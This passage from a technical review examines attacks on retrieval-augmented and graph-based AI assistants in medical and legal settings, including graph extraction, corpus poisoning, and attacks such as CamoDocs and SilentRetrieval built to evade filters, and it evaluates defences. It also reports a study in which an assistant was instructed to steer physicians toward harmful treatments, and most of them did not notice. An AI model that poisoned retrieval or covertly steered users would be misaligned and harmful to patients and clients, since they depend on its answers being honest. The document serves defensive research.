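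Gu and colleagues propose, but did not test, a detector that tracks each user's queries and blocks sequences that look like a breadth-first or depth-first search. False alarms could be a serious problem in a hospital, because a doctor who asks about a patient, then the patient's drugs, then what those drugs interact with is also following a path through the graph. The number of different patients a user asks about might be a better signal than the shape of the path, but it would not catch someone who wanted a single patient's records.

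Screening individual queries has a similar weakness. The trained classifier made no mistakes on its validation data, which contained the older attacks' wording, but it blocked only 26% of GRASP's queries.

### Showing the model less of the graph

The access rights described in the previous section can also protect a graph. In GraphRAG they have to cover the community summaries as well as the triples, because a summary that combines information about several patients could reveal one patient's diagnosis to someone who is allowed to read only another patient's record.

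Filters that narrow the results further also make the system less useful. Song and colleagues adjusted their two retrieval filters so that the quality of ordinary answers fell by less than 7%, and GRASP still had an F1 above 40. Liu and colleagues found that with a much stricter similarity threshold of 0.8, GraphRAG retrieved almost nothing for most questions, so the graph was of little use.

Summarising the retrieved material had much the same limits as it did with document stores. It reduced leakage from Liu and colleagues' untargeted queries but sometimes increased leakage from targeted ones.

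Shorter answers each reveal fewer neighbours. Gu and colleagues found that cutting the maximum answer from 200 tokens to 100 noticeably reduced recovery from large graphs with well-connected entities. The effect was smaller for small graphs, and an attacker can get around the limit by asking the model to continue. Song and colleagues tested a defence based on differential privacy, which adds noise as the model chooses its words, and found that it worked poorly. One setting lowered F1 on Qwen3 only from 75.4 to 70.0 and made ordinary answers 14% worse.

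Decoys were the most effective defence. GraphRAG gives the model its retrieved relations as a table. Song and colleagues added two columns of wrong entities to this table and told the model not to use them in answers. During an extraction attempt, the model tended to copy from the decoy columns. The researchers also gave every record the same identifier so that the model would confuse one relation with another.

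This protection is weaker than the low F1 scores suggest. With both measures in place, Qwen3's F1 was 15.5, but its recall was 53%. The attacker received more than half of the real relations, mixed with about ten times as many false ones, and could check any that looked interesting against other sources. The team also did not report an adaptive attack, in which someone who knew about the decoy columns asked for the genuine ones.

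### Planting false facts that only the owner can remove

*Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the stored graph. Its system, AURA, fills the graph with plausible false facts that only the owner's software can remove. AURA is meant to protect against a thief who steals the database itself and runs a private copy that the owner can't monitor.

AURA first chooses a small set of entities so that every relation involves at least one of them. In the patient graph above, Mrs Patel, Mr Jones and warfarin are enough. For each chosen entity, it generates false relations and fake entities that copy its connections, then keeps the candidate that changes the system's answers most. Every entity and relation in the graph carries an encrypted tag that records whether it is genuine. After retrieval, the owner's software decrypts the tags and discards the false material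 before passing the rest to the model.

On four general-knowledge question sets, without the key, the system gave wrong answers to 94% to 96% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. With the key, its answers were unchanged and took 1% to 14% longer. Cleaning the stolen graph helped the thief only slightly. The most effective method removed 20% of the planted facts, and 82% of the previously correct answers were still wrong.

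AURA does not stop any of the attacks that work by asking questions, because the system gives authorised users clean answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an insider could rebuild the graph this way, and rely on restricted access and monitoring to prevent it. AURA also does little for patients' privacy. The stolen file still contains Mr Jones's HIV diagnosis, perhaps beside a false one, so the method mainly protects the graph's commercial value.

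In a clinic, a filter failure could harm a patient. Suppose the graph contains the true fact that vitamin K reverses warfarin, and AURA has added the false one that protamine does. The false fact is plausible because protamine reverses a different blood thinner, heparin. If a doctor asks how to treat a bleeding patient on warfarin and the filter misses the false fact, the assistant may recommend the wrong drug. AURA selects false facts that are hard to recognise and that change the answer, and both qualities make them more dangerous to patients.

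This could happen without an attack. Staff might restore a backup on a server that lacks the key, connect a new tool directly to the database, or send a copy to a research partner. The clinic's own assistant would then be using the graph without the key, as a thief would. The 94% to 96% figure is only a rough guide to the result, since Wang and colleagues tested no clinical graph and also counted refusals and answers that gave both the true and the false fact. But they planted 252,145 false triples in one graph, and it would be unacceptable for even a very small share of that number to reach doctors.

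A clinic that used the method anyway would need software that gives no answer whenever it can't read a tag. It would also have to give the key to everyone who maintains the graph, because an editor without it could not tell a planted fact from a genuine mistake. The proposal makes more sense for the drug-discovery graph that Wang and colleagues use as their main example, because researchers would normally test a surprising answer in the lab before any patient depended on it.

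## Filtering and out-voting poisoned documents

A defender can stop a poisoned passage when it enters the corpus, when the retriever selects it, or when the model combines it with other passages to write an answer.

### Control over what enters the corpus

The earliest defence is provenance, a record of where each document came from, who added it and when. A hospital can let only a few people add to the corpus, accept documents only from listed sources, and use hashes to detect tampering. Like the approved list in the building-regulations experiment, these measures don't check content, so a false abstract in a journal that PubMed indexes would still have a good provenance record.

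A hospital could go further and admit only curated sources, but it would lose a great deal of literature. Xian and colleagues' textbook corpus came from 18 books and their StatPearls corpus from about 9,300 articles, while PubMed has millions of abstracts. They cite a benchmark in which retrieval from PubMed produced more accurate answers than retrieval from the textbooks.

A small corpus is also more vulnerable to a poisoned document once it gets in. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested an attack that plants one fluent document for each target question. The attack succeeded on 59.8% of questions when the corpus had 100,000 passages and on 41.5% when it had 21 million, because the planted document had to compete with more genuine passages in the larger corpus. A curated corpus is harder to get into, but a false document that does get in probably has less competition from genuine ones.

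A hospital could keep open literature in a separate index instead of excluding it, and show the doctor which index each claim came from. A law firm has to include its opponent's documents, but it can record which party supplied each one so that the assistant attributes claims to that party instead of presenting them as fact.

Human reviewers at the point of entry offer limited protection if they only read for suspicious text. Qian had ten people with experience in language-processing research rate 600 documents. They flagged 57% of the PoisonedRAG texts but only 15% of the SilentRetrieval ones, compared with 7% of genuine documents. In a smaller test, three volunteers who had edited Wikipedia thought that 78% of SilentRetrieval passages would pass a first review on the site. Neither group was asked to check the claims against other sources, which takes much longer but is the only kind of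 review that would catch a well-written falsehood.

### Measuring distance from clean documents

Xian and colleagues designed a detector to screen public documents before they enter a medical corpus. They first tried a common test for planted text, the length of each document's embedding. It caught fewer than half of the planted documents with the biomedical and scientific retrievers, because two embeddings can have the same length and point in very different directions. It caught over 95% with the general-text retriever, which gives longer documents longer embeddings, because the planted documents happened to be different in length from the genuine ones. An attacker could probably remove that difference.

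Their own detector starts from an anchor set of documents that the hospital knows to be clean and that relate to the questions it wants to protect. From the embeddings of these documents, it calculates the mean *μ* and the covariance matrix *S*, which records how widely they spread in each direction. It then scores a new embedding *X* as

*s*(*X*) = (*X* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ_β⁻¹ (*X* − *μ*), where Σ_β = (1 − *β*)*S* + *β*(Tr(*S*)/*d*)*I*

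Here *d* is the number of dimensions, Tr(*S*) is the total variance and *I* is the identity matrix. The score is a version of the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean relative to the spread in that direction. Even a small shift raises the score a lot if it is in a direction where clean documents hardly vary. The *β* term is included because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so *S* alone may be impossible to invert reliably.

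Suppose the clean embeddings have a mean of (4, 3) and a variance of 4 in the first dimension and 0.04 in the second. With *β* at zero, the scores are as follows.

| Document | Embedding | Length | Ordinary distance from the mean | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | (6, 3) | 6.7 | 2.0 | 2²/4 = 1 |
| Planted | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 1.4 | 1²/4 + 1²/0.04 = 25.25 |

The planted document's embedding has the same length as the mean embedding and lies closer to it than the genuine document's does, but the planted document's score is 25 times as high. If *β* were 1, the detector would use only ordinary distance and would rate the planted document safer than the genuine one. In the experiments, the detection rate was 99% with *β* at 0.01 or less and 95% to 98% with *β* at 0.2.

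The detector flags any document that scores higher than 95% of the anchor set. Across the three medical corpora, it caught over 98% of the planted documents, as well as over 95% of PoisonedRAG's texts. Xian and colleagues' explanation is that their planted documents stay close to the question, while genuine ones are nearly at right angles to it. That fits the general-text retriever, with angles of about 70°, better than the biomedical one, with angles of 41° to 53°. The detector worked with both retrievers, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

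By design, the threshold also flags about 5% of the anchor documents, all of them clean. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 100,000 of the 2 million PubMed abstracts in the study. Xian and colleagues don't report a separate rate for clean documents outside the anchor set. That rate could be higher, because a clean abstract on an unfamiliar subject may also lie far from the anchors.

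### Filtering the retrieved passages

Other filters run each time someone asks a question. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGuard, which first retrieves more passages than the model will receive. If the model normally receives five passages, RAGuard retrieves 15, so five planted texts make up a third of the retrieved passages instead of possibly all of them. RAGuard then applies two filters and passes the best five remaining passages to the model.

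The first filter looks for a change in fluency within a passage. It splits the passage in two and calculates *f*, the logarithm of perplexity, for each part. The filter uses two scores:

PD = *f*(first part) − *f*(second part)

PM = the larger of *f*(first part) and *f*(second part)

Suppose an attacker joins a string of words chosen to attract the retriever, with *f* = 7, to a fluent false statement of the same length, with *f* = 3. The average for the whole text is 5, which may look normal, but the difference of 4 is unusually large. RAGuard removes a passage if its PD is among the highest or lowest 2.5% of values in a random sample of 1,000 texts from the corpus, or if its PM is among the highest 2.5%.

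The second filter removes passages that are suspiciously similar to the question, again using the top 2.5% of the sample as its threshold. As described, this rule seems far too strict, because nearly all of the 15 best matches in a corpus of millions should be more similar to the question than 97.5% of randomly chosen texts. But Cheng and colleagues report few false alarms, so their software probably sets the threshold another way.

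*TrustRAG* (2025) describes a filter that relies on planted texts resembling each other when the same process wrote them. It sorts the retrieved embeddings into two groups and treats an unusually tight group as suspect. The sorting uses K-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each embedding to the group with the nearest average and then recalculates the averages. Because a single planted document has no similar texts to group with, the filter also compares wording with ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A second stage uses what the model learned in training along with the retrieved documents.

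Cheng and colleagues tested both systems on Natural Questions, MS-MARCO and HotpotQA, with five PoisonedRAG texts per question. The table also includes a simple filter based on the perplexity of the whole passage.

| Filter | Poisoned texts removed | Clean texts removed, under attack | Clean texts removed, no attack | Correct answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-passage perplexity | 41–59% | 40–70% | 20–22% | 52–67% |
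| TrustRAG | 92–98% | 55–69% | 21–47% | 56–77% |
| RAGuard | 92–96% | 3–10% | 3–6% | 97–99.9% |

TrustRAG caught as much poison as RAGuard but also discarded more than half of the clean texts. RAGuard needed both filters, since on MS-MARCO the fluency filter alone caught 65% of the poisoned texts and the similarity filter alone caught 20%. RAGuard added little to the running time. However, the last column may overstate how well it works. With no attack, Cheng and colleagues' systems answered almost every question correctly with RAGuard, whereas the default system in the original PoisonedRAG study answered only 70% to 83% of its target questions correctly.

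A larger pool helps only if it contains more relevant text. RAGuard's accuracy began to fall when the attacker planted more than seven texts per question. Cheng and colleagues found that most questions had at most five relevant clean texts in the corpus.

Losing clean passages does most harm when the model has no other source for the answer. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CamoDocs* by running TrustRAG, with no attack under way, on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that a model can't have learned about in training. TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, barely above the 3.3% the model achieved with no documents. Adjusting the filter's threshold never raised accuracy above 12.6%. On HotpotQA, where the model already knew some of the facts, TrustRAG removed only 13% of the documents, and accuracy fell from 49.1%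 to 43.7%.

A patient's notes and a client's case file are more like NeoQA than HotpotQA, because the model was not trained on their contents. A hospital that tested such a filter only on general medical questions could badly underestimate the loss.

### Answering from each passage separately

Unlike filtering, voting can work without identifying the poisoned passages, as long as they are outnumbered. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024; not to be confused with Xian and colleagues) introduces RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question separately from each passage or small group of passages and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group.

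If the question has a fixed set of possible answers, the system can take a majority vote. Suppose the retriever returns *k* passages and the attacker controls at most *k*′ of them. The planted passages push out the lowest-ranked genuine ones, so *k* − *k*′ genuine passages remain. Let *v*₁ be the number of these that produce the most common answer and *v*₂ the number that produce the runner-up. The vote can't change if

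*v*₁ − *v*₂ > *k*′

because the attacker can add at most *k*′ votes to the runner-up. This is a certified defence: the guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages for the pharmacist's question about warfarin and ibuprofen, and two of them are poisoned. The model reads the eight genuine passages one at a time. It answers "avoid" for six, misreads one and answers "safe", and finds nothing relevant in the last.

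| Passages | "Avoid" | "Safe" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight genuine | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Two poisoned | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The margin among the genuine votes is 6 − 1 = 5, which is more than 2, so two planted passages could not change the result. If the genuine votes had been four to two, the margin would have been 2, so the attacker could force a tie and the certificate would not apply.

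Now suppose the question is whether a patient with acute intermittent porphyria, a rare metabolic disease, can take phenobarbital, an epilepsy drug. The correct answer is no, because the drug can trigger a dangerous attack of the disease. The corpus has only two passages on the subject, so the other genuine passages that the retriever returns are irrelevant.

| Passages | "Avoid" | "Safe" | "I don't know" |
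|---|---|---|---|
| Two genuine and relevant | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Six genuine but irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Two poisoned | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The margin is 2, so with two genuine passages the correct answer still wins the vote against one poisoned passage but not against two, and a third would give the attacker a majority. Retrieving 50 passages would add only irrelevant ones. Xiang and colleagues consider the problem solvable only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones, because otherwise even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone.

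Most questions don't have a fixed set of answers, so RobustRAG has two other ways to combine the answers from separate passages. One extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and asks the model to write a final answer from the frequent keywords without seeing the passages. Suppose a keyword must appear in at least four answers and the attacker controls two passages. Keywords in four or more genuine answers always survive and those in fewer than two never do, so the attacker can only control whether those in two or three survive. To compute the certificate, RobustRAG checks every possible combination of these keywords and takes the worst resulting answer. The other method, intended for longer answers, adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token when it reads each passage separately. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one poisoned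 passage has limited influence on the total.

The main tests focused on small attacks, such as one poisoned passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. The certificate guaranteed that an attack would fail on 38% of the questions, though it might also fail on many of the others. In practice, RobustRAG reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG and prompt injection from over 90% to about 10%. The models tested were Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, all since replaced.

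When Cheng and colleagues planted five passages per question, RobustRAG answered only 53% to 63% of the questions correctly. This is consistent with the certificate, because an attacker who plants five passages can supply most or all of the five in the prompt. A hospital can't know in advance how many passages an attacker will plant, so it can't know whether the certificate's condition holds.

Answering from each passage separately also prevents the model from connecting facts in different passages. This would probably help against attacks that divide a false claim between documents, though these experiments didn't test such attacks. But it would also stop the model from linking a drug in one letter to an allergy in another. Larger groups of passages restore some of these links but weaken the vote. Ten passages in pairs give five answers, and two poisoned passages could corrupt two of them.

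### Giving reliable sources more weight

Weighting the sources could break the tie in the porphyria example. If the two genuine passages came from a national drug database and a specialist guideline, and each counted three times as much as an unknown web page, the correct answer would win by six votes to two.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a similar defence for web search that samples passages with weights based on their rank or reliability. Its guarantee holds only with high probability. Search rank is a risky basis for trust because Xian and colleagues' planted documents usually came first in the results. Xiang and colleagues also avoid relying on rank or date because an attacker can manipulate both. Weights based on provenance are harder to fake, but a false paper in a respected journal would also get a high weight.

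### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard against two adaptive attacks. In one, GPT-4 reworded the poisoned texts to look ordinary, and RAGuard caught 93% to 95% of them on the three main question sets. In the other, people rewrote the texts by hand, and it caught 98% to 99%. Both tests were fairly mild, because neither attack searched for wording that would stay within RAGuard's thresholds.

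Older attacks leave traces because their planted texts usually contain the target question and have embeddings that lie close together. CamoDocs, an attack by Jung and colleagues, leaves out the question, mixes true and false content, and changes words in the true part to spread the embeddings apart. The table shows attack success rates across three open models and three general-knowledge question sets, with ten planted documents per question.

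| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the question's wording in each document | 7–12% | 26–78% |
| Language model that screens each document | 58–64% | 27–71% |
| RobustRAG | 41–53% | 20–64% |
| TrustRAG | 6–14% | 9–29% |

Searching documents for the question's wording takes little compute, and it kept the success rate of every older attack in the study below 12%. An improved version that used a language model also caught reworded questions. This defence is worth having even though CamoDocs gets past it. RobustRAG did poorly because it assumes that most passages are genuine, and ten planted documents made that assumption false.

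CamoDocs also worked on newer commercial models. Averaged over seven defences, it succeeded on 62% of HotpotQA questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 55% with Claude Haiku 4.5. But HotpotQA was its best question set. On the other two, its average with the open models was only 25% to 35%.

Its documents would also look odd to a human reviewer, because the word changes leave phrases that make no sense in context. The documents' average perplexity was about 400, compared with 28 for the genuine Natural Questions passages in Qian's study. A strict perplexity limit, which was not among the seven defences, might therefore catch many of them.

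Qian's SilentRetrieval instead keeps its text fluent. It starts from a genuine passage that already ranks first for the question, adjusts the wording within a perplexity limit, and has a language model add a sentence containing the false claim. The attacker needs access to the retriever's internals. Documents prepared for one retriever reached its top ten for 85% of questions, and reached the top ten of five other retrievers for an average of 65%.

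| Detector | PoisonedRAG texts caught | SilentRetrieval texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | 78.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 as a filter | 71.4% | 14.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.9% | 31.6% |
| Simplified RAGuard | 52.3% | 34.2% |

The perplexity limit was almost useless here. Qian set it just above the 95th percentile for genuine passages, so it would also flag nearly 5% of them.

The last two rows are weaker evidence against the original detectors than they appear, because neither tested the original method exactly. Qian's version of RAGuard learned from examples of another attack, which the original doesn't do, and the distance test did not exactly reproduce Xian and colleagues' method, which uses a medical anchor set. Both versions also caught far fewer PoisonedRAG texts than the original studies reported. Still, all these detectors look for side effects of how attackers have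 written their texts so far, rather than checking whether a document is true. An attacker who knows the detector can try to avoid those side effects.

### What combined defences cost

Qian also tested layered defences. A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and then reorders the candidates. Hybrid retrieval combines embeddings with keyword matching. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B gave SilentRetrieval's false answer.

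| Defence | Attack success | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 1× |
| Reranker | 46.8% | 0.12 seconds longer |
| Hybrid retrieval and reranker | 41.5% | 0.12 seconds longer |
| Separate answers and a vote, 5 passages | 38.2% | 5× |
| Separate answers and a vote, 10 passages | 31.4% | 10× |
| All of these, 5 passages | 25.6% | 6× |
| All of these, 10 passages | 21.3% | 11× |

One planted document among ten could still win 31% of the votes, and the condition *v*₁ − *v*₂ > 1 suggests why. If only one or two of the genuine passages lead the model to the correct answer, a single false one can tie with them or come close, and a small error by the model then decides the result. Even on ordinary questions, very few of the ten retrieved passages may produce useful votes.

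When Qian adapted the attack to the reranker, the attack's success rate rose from 46.8% to 51.2%. With hybrid retrieval as well, it rose only from 41.5% to 44.1%, because the text then had to rank well in three different rankings at once. Qian didn't adapt the attack to the vote. All four answering models in the study date from 2023, so the rates may differ on current models.

A hospital can request the separate answers in parallel to shorten the wait, but it still has to pay for at least ten model calls to process ten passages. It could use voting only for questions about doses and drug interactions, where a wrong answer does the most harm.

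### Tests on medical and legal text

Of these researchers, only Xian and colleagues tested a defence on medical corpora, and none tested one on legal documents. Xian and colleagues attacked a legal collection but did not report how well their detector worked on it. The experiments with RAGuard, RobustRAG, CamoDocs and SilentRetrieval all used general questions, and Qian lists biomedical and legal text among the subjects that still need testing.

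These results may not carry over to medical and legal text, because genuine specialist documents can look suspicious. A general language model assigns low probability to drug names and laboratory values, so a perplexity threshold set on Wikipedia could reject ordinary clinical notes. RAGuard avoids part of this problem by taking its sample from the hospital's own corpus. A law firm's contracts, if drawn up from one template, would form the kind of tight group that TrustRAG treats as suspect. A legal question that names a case and a disputed point will also closely resemble the genuine passages about them, so high similarity is a poor sign of poisoning.

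### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If a pharmacist notices a wrong answer, the hospital needs to find the document behind it before it misleads someone else. This is possible only if the system recorded which passages it retrieved for that answer and which documents they came from. Cheng and colleagues class this tracing as forensics, separate from defences such as RAGuard, and cite two methods by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, from 2025 and 2026.

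One simple approach is to leave out one passage at a time and ask the question again. If the answer changes from "safe" to "avoid" when a passage is removed, that passage was decisive. This works even for a claim split between two documents, because removing either one breaks the deduction. It can fail when two planted passages make the same false claim, since either one is enough to support the answer.

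Answering from each passage separately has the opposite strengths. In the warfarin example, it would identify the three passages that lead to "safe", so the pharmacist could read those three instead of all ten. But it would miss a claim split between two passages, because neither passage produces the false answer alone. An investigator can reasonably use both methods, since together they need only about 20 extra model calls for ten passages.

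Both methods identify which passages support an answer but not which passages are false. In the porphyria example, they would find two passages on each side, and someone would have to consult an outside authority to learn which pair was wrong. Provenance records then show who supplied the false documents, so the hospital can check that source's other contributions. The hospital also has to delete the documents' embeddings and search its records for other answers that used the documents, so it can warn the doctors who received those answers.

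## Checking answers against a trusted graph or a human expert

A false claim does no harm until it appears in an answer and someone acts on it. A hospital or law firm can therefore have software or a professional check the finished answer, without knowing how the falsehood got in. Checking facts doesn't help against attacks that extract private data, because a leaked patient record is true and would pass the check.

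### Screening an answer against a medical graph

Alber and colleagues, who planted false articles in training text, also designed a screen for answers in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the answer and turns its medical statements into triples, leaving out vague terms such as "a medication".
2. MedCPT, an embedding model whose developers trained it on PubMed searches and the articles people then opened, finds the closest concepts and relation in a knowledge graph. It can match "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma", for example.
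3. The software checks whether the graph contains the resulting triple. If the original statement included a negation, the software reverses the result.
4. The software flags statements that fail, so that someone can review the answer.

The graph, BIOS, came from software that mined PubMed's abstracts and full-text articles. After removing synonyms, the team had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples.

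Suppose the graph contains (warfarin, may treat, atrial fibrillation) and (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin). The screen would handle four statements as follows.

| Statement in the answer | Closest triple | In the graph? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin treats atrial fibrillation | (warfarin, may treat, atrial fibrillation) | Yes | Passes |
| Warfarin treats migraine | (warfarin, may treat, migraine) | No | Flagged |
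| Warfarin does not treat migraine | (warfarin, may treat, migraine) | No, so the result is reversed | Passes |
| Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin | Possibly (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin) | Yes | Might pass by mistake |

The last row shows a possible weakness that has not been measured. "Safe with" denies an interaction without using a negative word, so the software might not reverse the result. Reversal also lets some false denials through. If a drug causes bleeding but the graph doesn't record this, a statement that it doesn't cause bleeding will pass.

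### How many alarms are false

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Those two figures imply its precision, the share of flagged passages that were actually harmful:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

Four out of five alarms were therefore correct. But precision depends on how many of the tested passages were harmful, which can be worked out from the screen's overall accuracy of 78.1%. If *h* is the harmful share, the screen missed 0.081*h* of all passages. With a precision of 80.3%, its false alarms made up 0.919*h* × 0.197/0.803, or about 0.2255*h*. These errors must add up to 21.9%:

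0.081*h* + 0.2255*h* = 0.219, so *h* ≈ 0.71

About 71% of the test passages were harmful, and the screen wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. A far smaller share of a hospital assistant's answers would normally be harmful. The table applies the same detection and false-alarm rates to 1,000 answers.

| Harmful answers per 1,000 | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
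|---|---|---|---|
| 715 (as in the test) | 657 | 161 | 80% |
| 100 | 92 | 508 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 559 | 1.6% |

If 1% of answers were harmful, staff would have to read about 60 false alarms for each harmful answer caught, and would probably soon ignore the alarms. The false-alarm rate could differ for a modern assistant, because the test passages came from small models that could only continue a sentence.

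Most of the false alarms probably came from true statements that the graph lacked or worded differently. When Alber and colleagues tested the screen on triples from the graph and scrambled versions of them, it was 99.4% accurate. Extracting the triples from real passages by hand instead of with GPT-4 raised the F1 score for individual triples only from 80.5% to 83.3%.

The choice of graph made a large difference. The team also tried UMLS, a US government resource that links medical terms from more than 200 vocabularies. They found it had few relations other than synonyms and no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. With UMLS, the screen caught 94.5% of harmful passages but, by the same calculation, also flagged about 92% of harmless ones.

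### What the graph can't catch

Such a screen flags true findings that are newer than its graph. It would often catch planted text that presents a falsehood as a recent update, as in the KEPo and CorruptRAG attacks, but it would also flag a real new drug warning. The doctor would need another source to tell the two apart.

An answer can also combine true facts into dangerous advice. Suppose an assistant tells a patient to keep taking warfarin for atrial fibrillation and to take ibuprofen for joint pain. Warfarin treats the first condition and ibuprofen the second, so both triples pass the check. The danger is in taking the drugs together, and the answer doesn't warn about it. Wrong doses and missing warnings can get through the same way.

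An attacker could also poison the graph itself, since BIOS draws on the same literature that Yang and colleagues exploited in their Scorpius attack.

### Later medical checkers

Later systems treat claims missing from the graph differently. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) combines a graph with a text check that estimates whether the retrieved passages support each claim. The text check alone offers little protection against a poisoned corpus, because a planted passage saying that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin would support an answer that repeats it.

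In the paper's example, an assistant claims that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, in these children, but the retrieved passages don't mention it. The text check gives the claim a probability *p* of 0.93, and the graph gives it a plausibility *s* of 0.05. If *p* is above 0.7 and *s* is below 0.3, the system combines them:

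*P*\* = σ(*β* logit(*p*) + (1 − *β*) logit(*s*))

Here logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and σ converts the result back to a probability. The combined score in the example is 0.18, so the system rejects the claim. This score implies a *β* of about 0.26, which gives the graph nearly three times the weight of the text.

In all other cases the system uses only the text check. An attacker could exploit this by planting a false passage about a drug the graph doesn't cover, since the system would then compare the false claim only with the retrieved passages, including the planted one. Ji and colleagues did not test their system against poisoning.

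Ji and colleagues tested how a graph's coverage affects the results. DRKG, a graph designed for finding new uses for existing drugs, covered 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims, while BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies, covered 94.2%. The system labelled 29.2% of claims as contradicted with the text check alone, 34.2% with DRKG and 25.2% with BioPortal. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between the graphs to coverage, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the graphs used different scoring methods and only BioPortal used the thresholds for *p* and *s*. DRKG also raised the share of contradicted claims overall but halved it for one of the three models that wrote the answers.

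In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) made UMLS more useful by looking for paths of several steps instead of a single direct relation. Their system, FAITH, finds the shortest path between the two entities in a claim and scores how well the relations along it fit the claim. It marks a claim as unverifiable if it can't find the entities in the graph.

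Twenty UK clinicians rated answers to 16 questions, and FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with their ratings. FAITH identified the claims that clinicians marked as the most incorrect in an answer with a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%. This makes FAITH useful for comparing models, but too unreliable for approving individual answers.

Zhou and colleagues also found that FAITH performed worse after they added random false relations equal to 20% of the graph. This experiment did not test an attack, which would need only a few well-chosen relations to create a short path supporting a particular false claim.

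| Checker | What it does with a claim the graph doesn't contain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues' screen | Flags it | Too many false alarms |
| MedRAGChecker | Relies on the retrieved passages if it can't link the claim to the graph | A planted passage supports the false claim |
| FAITH | Leaves it out of the score if an entity is missing | A false claim about a new drug goes unchecked |

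### Checking legal citations

Legal answers are easier to check in one respect, because they usually cite cases that software can look up. The check has to use a database rather than a model's memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models without database access, and even the best scored below 7 out of 100 at finding or completing citations. On the tasks that relied most on recall, 20 of the 21 models gave a specific authority that was wrong or a poor match more than 94% of the time.

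A failed search doesn't prove that a case is invented, because the database may lack it. The only error such a gap can cause is to make a real citation look false. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes checks of 40,840 academic and legal citations written by language models against four academic indexes and CourtListener, a database of US court decisions. The researchers classed 21.7% of the citations as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. To allow for gaps in CourtListener, they classed legal citations with no match there as unverifiable.

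A checker must confirm both that a cited case exists and that it supports the statement it is cited for. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the best AI agent tested reliably detected nonexistent cases and wrong case names but struggled with wrong page references, misquotations and misleading accounts of what a case said. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) separates the question of whether a citation supports a legal statement from whether it is fabricated. Its hardest test keeps the correct case and changes only the page number, so the checker has to read the cited page and compare it with the statement.

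A real, accurately quoted case can still be a bad authority, because a later court may have overruled it or its facts may be too different from the client's. If an attacker has removed the record of the overruling from a publisher's knowledge graph, a check that uses the same graph will miss it.

A valid citation proves even less when the attacker has planted the source. The assistant can correctly cite a false abstract in PubMed, or a misleading letter that an opponent disclosed. A citation checker will confirm that the document exists and supports the answer, so citation checking mainly defends against models that invent sources.

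### Whether a professional would notice

People who sell or use these systems may argue that a doctor or lawyer reads every answer and would notice anything dangerous. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 225 physicians from 42 countries. The physicians all had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions, and used an AI assistant to decide on diagnoses and treatments in anonymised cases from that field.

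Each physician unknowingly used two versions of the same model, one instructed to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful. The results cover 2,485 decisions that the assistant tried to influence.

| | Assistant steering towards correct options | Assistant steering towards harmful options |
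|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

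The study is a preprint posted on 7 October 2026 and hasn't been peer reviewed. Its comparison also doesn't show how the physicians would have done without AI. The other assistant steered them towards the right answer, so the gap may exaggerate the harm compared with working alone.

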